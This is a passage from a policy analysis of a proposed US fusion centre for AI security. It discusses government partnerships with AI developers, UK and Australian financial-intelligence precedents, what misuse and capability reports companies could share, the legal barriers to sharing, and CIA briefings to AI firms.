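Trump's order to the DNI was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. Most of the memorandum is about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but one paragraph concerns the security of AI developers. That paragraph gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, ODNI and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI from threats such as large-scale distillation.

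The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, securing data centres, doing joint security research and running joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. These exercises would partly answer the security question. But every item is optional and companies take part voluntarily, so a developer could presumably accept the intelligence and decline the exercises. The memorandum does not specify who would choose what a partnership studies. Hersman points out that Trump did not order a fusion centre, although she thinks the agencies could have created one as part of this task.

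Companies that volunteer may also feel pressure to cooperate. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes this to mean companies that keep limiting how the government uses their technology, and links it to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain purposes, including threat intelligence sharing. An agency could therefore stop buying from a developer but continue to exchange warnings with it.

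Several other tasks had the same 120-day deadline. Agencies were to speed up their buying of AI models, exchange data and models with one another, train their staff and begin to set up a reserve of outside AI experts. They also had to draft baseline security practices and standard methods for testing AI. A fusion centre could use these practices and methods to assess its members' security, but they are meant for the systems that national security agencies use, so they may not cover a developer's unreleased models.

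It is hard to tell what the memorandum has led to. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). On 4 October, the day after the deadline, Trump put the DNI in charge of his new AI task force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI laboratories to defend them against foreign spies who were "actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). Any of these could be a result of the memorandum, but no official has publicly made the connection, and no list of partners has appeared.

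According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA's December statement also seemed to be a response to reports that it was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that laboratories had paused work under pressure. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the affair to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

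This is the best recent evidence for letting companies raise questions, because officials could hardly have asked about a breakthrough they did not know was coming. But the news also showed how capable the companies' models were, so it is weak evidence that the companies would be equally forthcoming about their own failures. The conversation was also secret for months, so banks and hospitals, which depend on encryption too, had no chance to ask how long they had to replace it.

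### The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce

Governments have more experience of letting banks help choose the questions. Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) began in 2015 as a 12-month pilot. The UK government says that the Home Office, the National Crime Agency (NCA), the City of London Police, the British Bankers' Association and several financial institutions developed it together.

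Slides hosted by the British Virgin Islands Financial Services Commission describe how JMLIT was organised in its earlier years. In its operations group, police and bank staff worked on suspected laundering that ran through several institutions. An investigator could reach up to 13 banks at once, instead of approaching each separately as before. Expert groups studied the methods behind the main threats, and one looked at future threats. JMLIT also sent less sensitive warnings to other banks, particularly small ones.

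Priorities come from two levels. The upper level is the Economic Crime Strategic Board, a public-private body that the Home Secretary and the Chancellor of the Exchequer chair jointly. It meets twice a year to "set priorities, direct resources and scrutinise performance", according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Senior UK government ministers chair new public-private economic crime taskforce*. The board covers economic crime in general, so it supervises much more than JMLIT. In February 2021, for example, it reviewed the national plan against economic crime and commissioned further action (UK government).

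Lower down, police and banks can agree in the operations group which threats come first. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, represents its members on the taskforce (UK Finance's *Anti-money laundering*). Staff at the National Crime Agency look for individual cases in which JMLIT could help, develop them and authorise their referral. A bank can therefore argue about priorities, but it has no formal veto over a case.

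Everyone who attends the operations group's briefings must be vetted. The legal basis for sharing information is section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which lets anyone give the NCA information that helps it do its job, without breaching a duty of confidence. The NCA can pass information on for permitted purposes, and a formal agreement sets out the details. Information goes through the agency because the section does not give banks a general right to share customers' details with one another.

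According to the UK government, by 2019 JMLIT had supported more than 600 investigations and contributed directly to more than 150 arrests and the seizure or freezing of over £34 million. These figures are some evidence that bank staff gave the police useful help. They do not prove how much difference that help made, because the police would have solved some of these cases anyway and officials may have picked the ones most likely to succeed. Nor can they be used to tell whether members avoided a subject, because they leave out investigations that nobody opened.

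Outside opinion is divided and concerns the partnership model more than these numbers. Euromoney's *JMLIT* notes that Europol and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, both promote such partnerships. It also reports a debate in Britain about "policy capture", in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it. Banks had avoided a new criminal law while the government came to rely more on cooperation with them. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns legislation and is not evidence that a bank ever got JMLIT to drop a topic. Parliament did create a new corporate offence, failure to prevent fraud, in 2023.

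### Australia's Fintel Alliance

Australia has given companies a more senior role. AUSTRAC, the government agency that leads the Fintel Alliance, both gathers financial intelligence and regulates how banks guard against money laundering. The alliance began in 2017 with 19 public and private organisations, including the four largest banks, Western Union and PayPal (The Strategist, *Fintel Alliance*, 2017). It now has 30 members and operates on the principles of "shared governance, shared strategy and shared investment", according to AUSTRAC's *Discover purpose behind Fintel Alliance*.

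Public and private members also share leadership of the alliance. Cassandra Hewett, head of financial crime risk at the bank ANZ, has co-chaired its Executive Board (Financial Newswire's *AUSTRAC commits to expanding analytics hub as core priority*). The board replaced a Strategic Advisory Board, and in 2021–22 it pressed members to take on more kinds of work (AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract 2021–22* (2022)). Its discretion is limited because part of the alliance's job is to carry out the government's intelligence priorities. The board probably has most influence over which of those priorities get attention and what form the work takes.

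Companies second staff to the Fintel Alliance, and bank analysts work in the same room as AUSTRAC's. In 2023–24 the alliance introduced a system for sharing classified information in real time, according to AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract 2023–24* (2024). Bank employees who use it presumably need security clearances. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Australia's Fintel Alliance* explains that the members have also agreed a protocol on what government and private organisations may share with each other. AUSTRAC's powers over financial information come mainly from the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006.

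AUSTRAC presents one recent project as proof that the arrangement works. Members pooled a large set of cash transaction data, as the law allowed, and government and bank analysts searched it together. Within a few days they had identified major criminal networks, and the police then acted against them. The project demonstrates fusion well, since no bank could have found the same patterns in its own records. It is weaker evidence of reduced crime than JMLIT's totals, which at least include arrests and money. AUSTRAC was also judging its own project, and only an outside evaluation could establish how many of these networks the police would have missed without it.

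A board with a bank executive as co-chair might not ask how well the banks themselves obey the law. Australia has not had to rely on the alliance's board for this, because AUSTRAC is also a regulator, with powers that the board does not control. In August 2017, a few months after the launch, AUSTRAC took the Commonwealth Bank, a founding member, to court for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and the bank agreed to pay A$700 million. Westpac, another founding member, agreed to pay A$1.3 billion in 2020 in a second AUSTRAC case. A joint board for AI would be much riskier if no agency could inspect its members without their consent.

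Finance is also an easier case than AI. JMLIT and the Fintel Alliance mostly investigate criminals who abuse banks, whom both the banks and the police want to catch. An AI centre would have plenty of similar work, such as tracing a customer who tries to build malware with several companies' models. But it would also have to assess the AI industry itself, and in that work its members' interests could easily differ from the government's.

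### Three ways to choose the questions

The government can choose the centre's questions alone, choose them with companies on a joint board, or take proposals from companies and make the final choice itself. Under any of these methods, the centre may drop a topic because it embarrasses a member or adopt one because it helps a member.

| Who decides | Could an embarrassing topic disappear? | Could a self-serving topic get in? |
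| --- | --- | --- |
| Government alone | Companies cannot vote it down, but they can withhold evidence | Yes, through private lobbying |
| Joint board | Yes, especially if the board works by consensus | Yes, if members share an interest in it |
| Government, with companies free to propose | Officials can insist on it, but companies can still withhold evidence | Yes, but there can be a record of who proposed it |

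If the government decides alone, the China question is certain to be on the list, because the President has already put it there. Officials also have good reason to ask about security, because they fear that China will steal American research. But they may not know enough to ask in time, as the encryption episode showed. Excluding companies would not end their influence, since technology executives have already shown that they can telephone the President when they dislike a plan. Such a call may leave no record in the centre's files.

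On a joint board, the China question would pass easily. Members would probably disagree about the security question, because they are competitors. A developer with excellent security might welcome a comparison that made a rival look careless, while a developer with poor security would fight it. A consensus rule would let the developer with poor security block the question, and a majority rule would let the others use the centre against a competitor. The most likely outcome may be a compromise such as "What are good practices for protecting AI models?" That is a sensible topic, but officials would not learn from the answer which developers' models a foreign spy could currently steal. Hersman wants companies to share in governing her centre, but she does not say whether they would vote on its questions.

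JMLIT comes closest to the last method, although banks there also help to agree the priorities. In an AI centre, a developer could submit the China question in writing and explain why the answer matters. Officials could then improve the wording. "How far behind are Chinese laboratories?" implies that they are behind, and behind at everything. Officials could instead ask how the two countries compare on particular tasks, whether the gap is growing, and what could suddenly close it. Theft is one obvious possibility, so a study requested by members would also cover their own security.

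A right to propose without a veto seems the best of the three. Companies can warn officials about things that only they can see, and no member can formally stop a question about itself. Officials would still have to guard against receiving many proposals that flatter the companies making them. They could keep a list of every proposal, who made it and what happened to it, and let other members and an outside reviewer read it. The list would at least show whether, for example, nine out of ten accepted questions came from two companies. Outsiders such as banks and hospitals, which depend on AI security but don't sell AI, could have the same right to propose.

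The remaining weakness is that the centre relies on developers to volunteer evidence. British banks must report suspicions of money laundering whether or not they belong to JMLIT, but an AI developer that dislikes the security question can send a vague answer or leave. Developers want the government's secret intelligence about who is trying to steal from them, so the government could offer it only to companies that agree to let the centre test their security. Some might refuse, and in a centre with half a dozen developers, losing even one would leave a large gap in the information available to the others. The government would also have to keep warning a company that refused about urgent threats, because the theft of its model would harm the whole country.

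## What the companies report, and what protects them when they do

Hersman would limit companies' reports to a fusion centre to information about threats: patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and the model's answers, findings about what a model can do, doubts about whether some information is safe to publish, and evidence of foreign targeting. She would exclude proprietary information and logs that identify users. A centre would also want early access to unreleased models and quick notice of break-ins at the developers, which companies have more reason to withhold.

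### What each kind of report can show

A developer's abuse team is usually the first to notice suspicious users. Suppose it finds forty accounts, opened in the same week, each asking for help with a different part of one piece of malware. The team can delete names, email addresses and unrelated conversations and still report the dates, the order of the questions and the tricks that got past the model's safeguards. The centre can then ask other developers whether they have seen the same pattern, and intelligence agencies whether it resembles a known group's work.

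Deleting names makes it harder to tell whether two companies are describing the same person. The companies could convert email addresses into codes with the same secret formula, so that identical codes would show a match without revealing the address. But a careful spy will use a different address with each company, and the centre would then have to rely on behaviour alone to link the accounts.

Automated filters usually flag dangerous prompts and outputs, and specialists at the company may read the worst of them. For these reports, the centre needs the exact text, because a summary such as "a user asked about a virus" could describe a student revising for an exam or someone stuck on the last step of building a weapon. The company can remove everything about the user, but it has to leave the dangerous content in. Analysts with access to intelligence could then check whether the question matches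 a problem that a known weapons programme is trying to solve. The centre would also accumulate the most dangerous answers that AI models have given, and would have to guard them accordingly.

Test results on a model's abilities come from the developer's own staff or from testers it hires, often before release. The Federation of American Scientists' Biden-era proposal, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, recommends that such a report include every test of abilities that could do serious harm, the steps the company has taken to reduce the risk, and the computing power used in training. In its main example, a developer finds that a new model can break into simulated computer systems without help. The developer tells a government coordinator, who tells CISA. The agency confirms the result and arranges for the operators of power grids and other infrastructure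 to use the model to find their own weaknesses first.

A developer can leave its training methods out of such a report but should include the test conditions, because a model that fails a hacking test when it has an hour and its safeguards are on may pass when it has a week and they are off. The Federation's proposal estimates that an office with $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

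A developer's security staff will often be the first to discover a break-in, although an intelligence agency may see the stolen files abroad before the company knows they are missing. In its report, the company can leave out customers' data and describe only how the attackers got in and what they took. The centre can warn other developers about how the attackers got in. Knowing what they took could change its strategic assessments, especially if they took a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Companies will be least willing to report such a theft, since the news could frighten customers and investors.

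Failed attempts are less embarrassing to report than successful ones. An engineer may get a message from a recruiter who seems too interested in chip supplies, or a company's logs may show signs of distillation. One odd message looks like spam, but a centre that learns of similar messages to engineers at three companies can recognise a campaign. It needs the recruiter's details and the wording of the messages, but usually not the engineers' names.

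Reports of flaws in ordinary software already go to a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Inside Privacy notes that it was receiving reports from a range of industries when the White House announced it in July.

### Early access to unreleased models

Early access to a model lets officials run their own tests instead of having to trust the developer's. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that also led to Gold Eagle, set up a voluntary scheme for this access. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides how capable at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model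 to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners.

The order requires appropriate terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and it may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. The window for developers is much shorter than the 90 days in the order that Trump declined to sign in May.

The scheme is only partly voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over access, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can assess any model's cyber abilities and need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that developers cannot see or contest the secret benchmark behind the label.

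Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models.

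NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models", but he did not say which companies were taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the scheme covers most of the leading models or only a few.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Companies that join may also face harder questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests.

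CAISI runs an older scheme, under which its predecessor made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Rozen and Godoy of Reuters report that the tests focus on "demonstrable risks", such as the use of a model to attack American infrastructure.

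These results would be useful to a fusion centre, but fewer of them may now become public. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are right, outside researchers can no longer check how the tests were done. That would make it harder to contradict a developer that disputes an unfavourable result or overstates a favourable one.

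Neither scheme deals properly with models that a developer keeps for its own use. The 2024 agreements, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, give access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The 30 days in the executive order also count back from a planned release, so that period never starts if the developer plans no release. The developer could still ask the NSA whether its internal model qualifies, but it has no deadline for asking and little to gain.

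Developers sometimes fill this gap voluntarily, as when they warned the NSA and CAISI about their progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. A fusion centre could make such warnings routine by asking for a report whenever an internal model passes an agreed test score, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Legal reasons to say nothing

Half a dozen competitors that pool information risk breaking antitrust law. If developers tell one another what their next models can do, each learns how far ahead or behind it is, and they could use that knowledge to agree on slower releases or higher prices. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement to reassure companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Such information is mostly technical, such as malware signatures,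 and reveals little about a competitor's prices or plans.

Hersman treats the statement as a useful precedent for AI. It fits reports of suspicious users well, since the details of a criminal's method have little commercial value, but it fits test results badly because a warning about what an unreleased model can do also reveals information about a future product. Hersman proposes that companies send anonymised data to the centre, which would combine it so that competitors never exchange it directly. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Congress could pass a safe harbour for safety information, or the Federal Trade Commission could issue a letter promising not to act. The letter would be quicker, but it would not stop a private company from suing.

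Export controls create a different problem. Laws against the spread of weapons restrict who may receive certain technical information, and a developer's safety tests can produce such information. If testers find that a model can correct a serious mistake in a plan to make a nerve agent, the finding is an urgent warning, but the corrected plan may itself be controlled. Hersman writes that a laboratory that shares controlled findings can face civil penalties and even criminal liability, so saying nothing may be safer for the laboratory.

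A centre could reduce this risk by specifying who may receive such findings and how to send them. Hersman thinks a complete solution may need new legislation. The Federation's proposal would have sent reports to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau has relevant expertise, but it also enforces export controls, so developers would be as wary of it as of any host that regulates them. The proposal lists CAISI's predecessor, which was not a regulator, as an alternative.

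Privacy law and customer trust limit what a company can reveal about its users. Many people tell chatbots about their health, marriages or employers, and very few of them are planning attacks. A company can usually describe a suspicious pattern without naming anyone, but removing every clue to the user's identity from a long conversation may be hard. A biologist who mentions a rare disease and a small town, for example, is easy to identify. The centre would therefore do better to start with short extracts and ask for more only when analysts can explain why they need it.

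Companies also worry about trade secrets. The public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, so a competitor could use a request to look for clues about a developer's methods. The law exempts trade secrets, but a company may not want to rely on an official's judgement of what counts as one. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the office receiving reports set out in advance which information it would exempt. Nondisclosure agreements would deal with leaks by the centre's members, and Hersman wants them in place before the centre opens.

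The last obstacle is liability. When a developer reports that its model helped someone to design malware, the report creates a dated record that the company knew about the problem. A victim's lawyer or a regulator could then ask why it did not act sooner. Hersman proposes a safe harbour for companies that act in good faith, along with firewalls against punitive use of what they share. A sensible safe harbour would stop the report from being used as evidence against the company without excusing the conduct it describes. If a developer ignored a known weakness for six months before reporting it, a victim should still be able to sue, but would have to prove the case from other evidence.

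### The 2015 act and its repeated expiry

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already removes several of these obstacles for cyber defence. It lets companies share threat information voluntarily with the government and with each other, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). It protects companies that follow its rules from some lawsuits and from antitrust law. Before sharing, they must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the shared information is exempt from freedom of information requests and that sharing it does not waive legal privilege. The act also limits how regulators may use the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing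 Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

But the act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", meaning signs of an attack on computer systems and ways of stopping one. The table shows how far the act probably covers each type of AI report.

| Report | Main legal worry | Protection under the 2015 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious users | Privacy | Likely for hackers, unlikely for people asking about pathogens |
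| Dangerous prompts and outputs | Export controls, privacy | Likely for malware, unlikely for biology or chemistry |
| Test results | Antitrust, trade secrets | Doubtful, because an ability is not an attack |
| Early access to models | Trade secrets | Doubtful; companies rely mainly on terms agreed with the government |
| Security breaches | Lawsuits and regulators | Likely for technical details of the attack |
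| Foreign targeting | Antitrust, if developers compare notes | Likely for hacking, arguable for distillation |

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that Congress should add terms for things like distillation attacks. His argument is plausible for cyber threats, but it doesn't help a company that wants to report a chemist's conversation with its model. The act would therefore give the weakest protection to companies reporting to a centre that began with biology, as Hersman proposes.

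Congress has also struggled to keep the act in force. It first expired on 30 September 2025, after ten years. Short extensions then carried it to 30 January, 30 September and 11 December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported that on 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the act again.

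Renewing the act has support in both parties. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported in November that 35 industry groups were asking Congress to extend it. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants the bill to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His proposal addresses a different problem from sharing malware signatures, but an AI centre would have to take the concern seriously because it would handle what people had written to a chatbot. Matishak expects the Democrat Maggie Hassan to lead the committee next year. She has co-sponsored a bill to extend the act until 2035, so the prospects for renewal may improve.

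It is not clear how much damage the uncertainty has done. Some organisations reportedly stopped sharing during the 2025 lapse, but Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That would be the more serious effect for an AI fusion centre, because nearly every member would be new to sharing. Companies that kept sharing while the act was out of force may also have been exposed. One Senate bill would have protected them retroactively, which suggests that its sponsors thought they were.

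### The channels companies already have

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative is the nearest tested precedent for companies reporting to a fusion centre. In January 2025, CISA published an AI playbook for the collaborative, which explains how members can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what legal protections apply, and what CISA will do with the reports. A company's lawyers will find it easier to approve a report if they know in advance which agencies will read it and whether anyone will publish it.

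The playbook covers only the security of AI systems, so it would help a developer whose model leaks customers' data but not one whose model has just become good at virology. Adoption is voluntary, and no public figures show how many companies have adopted it or how many reports they have sent. The collaborative's membership rules are also unclear, and a company that does not know who the other members are will be careful about what it reveals.

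In a related CISA scheme, companies and agencies voluntarily exchange technical signs of attacks through an automated system under the 2015 act. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the volume shared had fallen by more than 90 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major participant had stopped contributing. The legal protections were in force throughout, so they were evidently not enough to prevent the drop.

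In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security launched ANCHOR-CI, a forum where companies and officials can discuss threats. It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which hosted such discussions in private until the administration ended it in March 2025. Matt Hayden, a former senior official at the department, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the new forum lets CISA quickly call meetings about an emerging threat. CISA's director can also add individual companies to one of the 16 sectors the government treats as critical infrastructure, such as information technology.

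AI has no sector of its own, so this power could bring in a frontier developer before anyone creates an AI sector. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to go further and make AI a seventeenth sector, with CISA in charge. Hayden expects that to cause a dispute between departments. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on what came before. Even if it does, developers would need secure systems and legal protection, as well as meetings, before they could hand over the conversations and test results that analysts want to study.

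Developers can also share information without the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is probably the quickest way to warn a competitor about a new jailbreak, since no official needs to approve the message. But it also raises the antitrust problem most directly, and members cannot check a suspicion against secret intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the forum also agree on a standard form for reporting dangerous capabilities. If one developer rates a risk "high" and another rates the same risk "moderate", a centre that combines their reports will have trouble comparing their models.

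### What silence means

All these channels depend mainly on what companies choose to report, and those choices can give a misleading impression of how much misuse occurs. Suppose one developer employs fifty people to look for misuse and reports 200 suspicious accounts in a year, while another employs five people and reports ten. The second company may have fewer customers who misuse its products, or it may miss most of those who do. If the first company then improves its detection and reports 400 accounts, an analyst might mistake the increase for a doubling of AI misuse.

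A company that reports nothing is even harder to interpret. In an invented example, analysts see a 30 per cent chance that someone will seriously misuse a developer's model in the next three months. The developer detects 40 per cent of such cases and reports half of those, so the centre would hear of only one in five. After three months without a report, the chance that serious misuse occurred would still be about 26 per cent. If the developer reported everything it detected, that chance would be about 20 per cent. If it also detected 90 per cent of cases, the chance would be about 4 per cent. The centre therefore needs to know how thoroughly each company looks for misuse, as well as whether it honestly reports what it finds.

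The gaps will also be systematic. A failed attack by foreign spies reflects well on a developer, and reporting it may even help the developer win government protection. A developer has much less reason to report that its own employee left a model unprotected. A centre could therefore collect accurate information on foreign hackers but very little on careless developers, and conclude that the hackers are the only problem.

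A centre could reduce the distortion by asking each developer to state every three months, even when it has nothing to report, which kinds of misuse it looked for, how many conversations it examined, by what method, and what it found. A statement that it found nothing would then be a claim that someone could check and that the company might be embarrassed to get wrong. Analysts could also compare these statements with other evidence. If an intelligence agency knows that a hacking group used a certain model in March, and the developer's report covering March doesn't mention it, the centre would learn that the developer either missed the activity or didn't disclose it.

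The government could also make some reports compulsory. President Biden did so in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. But the requirement depended on presidential authority, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists had foreseen this risk and wanted Congress to write the requirement into law for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would have affected only a few large companies. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether Congress should keep relying on voluntary engagement.

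A company under a legal duty to report may send only what the law demands, worded by its lawyers to reveal as little as possible, and stop sending the informal warnings that were more useful. It therefore makes sense to keep the compulsory list short and factual. A stolen model and an internal model that passes a dangerous threshold are good candidates, because a centre can define both fairly clearly and needs to know about every case. An engineer's unease about a strange pattern in the logs is harder to define, and the centre will hear about it only if the engineer's company trusts the centre's staff.

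## What governments tell the companies

Developers will probably report more to a fusion centre if it gives them useful information in return. Governments can tell them who is trying to steal their models. But intelligence agencies may also know things about foreign laboratories that would help a developer build a better model or avoid an expensive mistake. American agencies have long had a policy against spying to give companies that kind of help.

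### How a secret reaches a company

To read secret intelligence, a person needs a clearance, which means that the government trusts them, and a "need to know", which means that their job requires that particular secret. Fortune (2026) cites Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, who explains that an analyst working on Iraq has no reason to read what covert sources report about China. Agencies divide up their secrets this way so that one leak does less damage.

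An employee of an AI company can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors the application. Investigators then look into the person's finances, foreign contacts and past, which can take months. A company that wants to keep secret documents on its premises needs its own clearance, and officials check whether foreigners own or influence the company. Developers that do classified work already have some cleared staff, but these may be the engineers who install models on military networks, and their clearance does not entitle them to read a report about spies targeting the company's own laboratory.

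One-time briefings are quicker. Officials give someone access to secret information for a single meeting, and the person signs a nondisclosure agreement. In 2013 the FBI used one-day clearances to tell bank staff, over secure video links, who was attacking their websites. But people briefed this way cannot easily ask a follow-up question if their engineers find something odd a week later.

The most sensitive briefings take place in rooms that officials have approved as safe from eavesdropping. Visitors leave their phones and laptops outside, and their notes usually have to stay in the room, so executives may have to rely on memory to pass on a technical warning at the office. They may discuss it only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know, and only in a suitable place. This duty of secrecy lasts for life, and breaking it can be a crime.

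An agency can share information more widely by downgrading it, which means lowering its level of secrecy. The agency that collected the information normally has to agree, because it knows best which words could expose a source. An agency can also write a report with a tear line, below which the text is fit for wider sharing. Suppose an agent inside a Chinese company has watched the company buy access to American models through a reseller. The text above the tear line would describe the agent's position and what the agent saw. The text below it would warn that foreign companies are using resellers, and advise developers to look for groups of accounts that share a payment method and send nearly identical prompts.

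An engineer without a clearance could use that advice the same afternoon but could not judge how well supported it was. The strongest evidence for it would still be in the classified text above the line.

Governments can release some warnings publicly, so that start-ups can read them as soon as large companies such as OpenAI can. In April 2026, for example, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, released a memorandum on what he described as industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to extract American AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

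### When a company knows but cannot act

Suppose the head of security at a developer has a clearance and learns that foreign spies have found a flaw in the software that stores the company's unreleased models. The three engineers who understand that software have no clearance, so the head of security can ask them to review it but cannot tell them which part to look at or why. They have a product launch on Friday, so they spend an hour on the review and find nothing.

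Giving the engineers security clearances would help if they were US citizens and the problem could wait for months. But the agency might still object to the repair. If the company rewrites an obscure piece of code the day after the spies discuss it, the spies may realise that someone is listening to them. The agency could then lose a source that would have warned of the next ten attacks. The head of security could hide the repair inside a larger update, but the flaw would stay open until the update was ready.

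A fusion centre could reduce this problem by having a cleared engineer help write the text below the tear line. An intelligence analyst knows which details would expose a source but may not know which ones an engineer needs. The engineer might explain that the repair team doesn't need the name of the spy service but must know which version of the software has the flaw. They could then look for wording that protects the source and still leads the repair team to the right file.

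### The CIA briefings

Warren P. Strobel of *The Washington Post* disclosed the CIA programme on 8 December 2026. Stan reports that one current and two former US officials told the newspaper the agency was giving American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis to help them keep their lead over China. The briefings cover China's AI strategy, where the country is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its intelligence services are trying to obtain.

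According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), a current and a former official said that CIA briefings went to the main developers of large language models, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. One former official said the CIA had created a new internal unit to run the programme. The current official said Congress knew about it.

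Much of this is unconfirmed. The *Post* could not establish which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, ODNI did not respond, and the companies either declined to comment or did not reply. The *Post* disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, though the story does not obviously favour the company.

It is also unclear what Congress was able to do. A short notice to a few senior members would be a much weaker check than a hearing at which they could ask who receives what. The published accounts also don't show whether the briefings go to security staff or to researchers, or whether every company gets the same information. These details matter because the reported subjects have such different uses. A company told which of its technologies Chinese spies want can protect them, but information about where Chinese laboratories are struggling can help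 it plan its own research.

The disclosure followed a change in what the CIA would say publicly about its spying. In September its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the United States was spying more broadly on China, including on Chinese companies, according to *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua also reported that he called companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported more cautiously that Ellis had implied US agencies were spying on Beijing. Neither article reports Ellis announcing that American companies would receive the results.

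### The rule against spying for companies

David Cohen, who was deputy director of the CIA under Presidents Obama and Biden, wants to abolish the rule. He traces its history in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to Detroit carmakers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected the idea as "inappropriate". Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, raised economic espionage again inside the agency, but his officers strongly resisted it.

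The end of the Cold War reopened the debate. In 1991 Turner, by then out of office, asked why America should hesitate to steal economic secrets if economic strength now mattered as much as military power. Many people in the CIA still disliked the idea. Around that time, a case officer told the agency's director, Robert Gates, that he was prepared to die for his country, "but not for a company".

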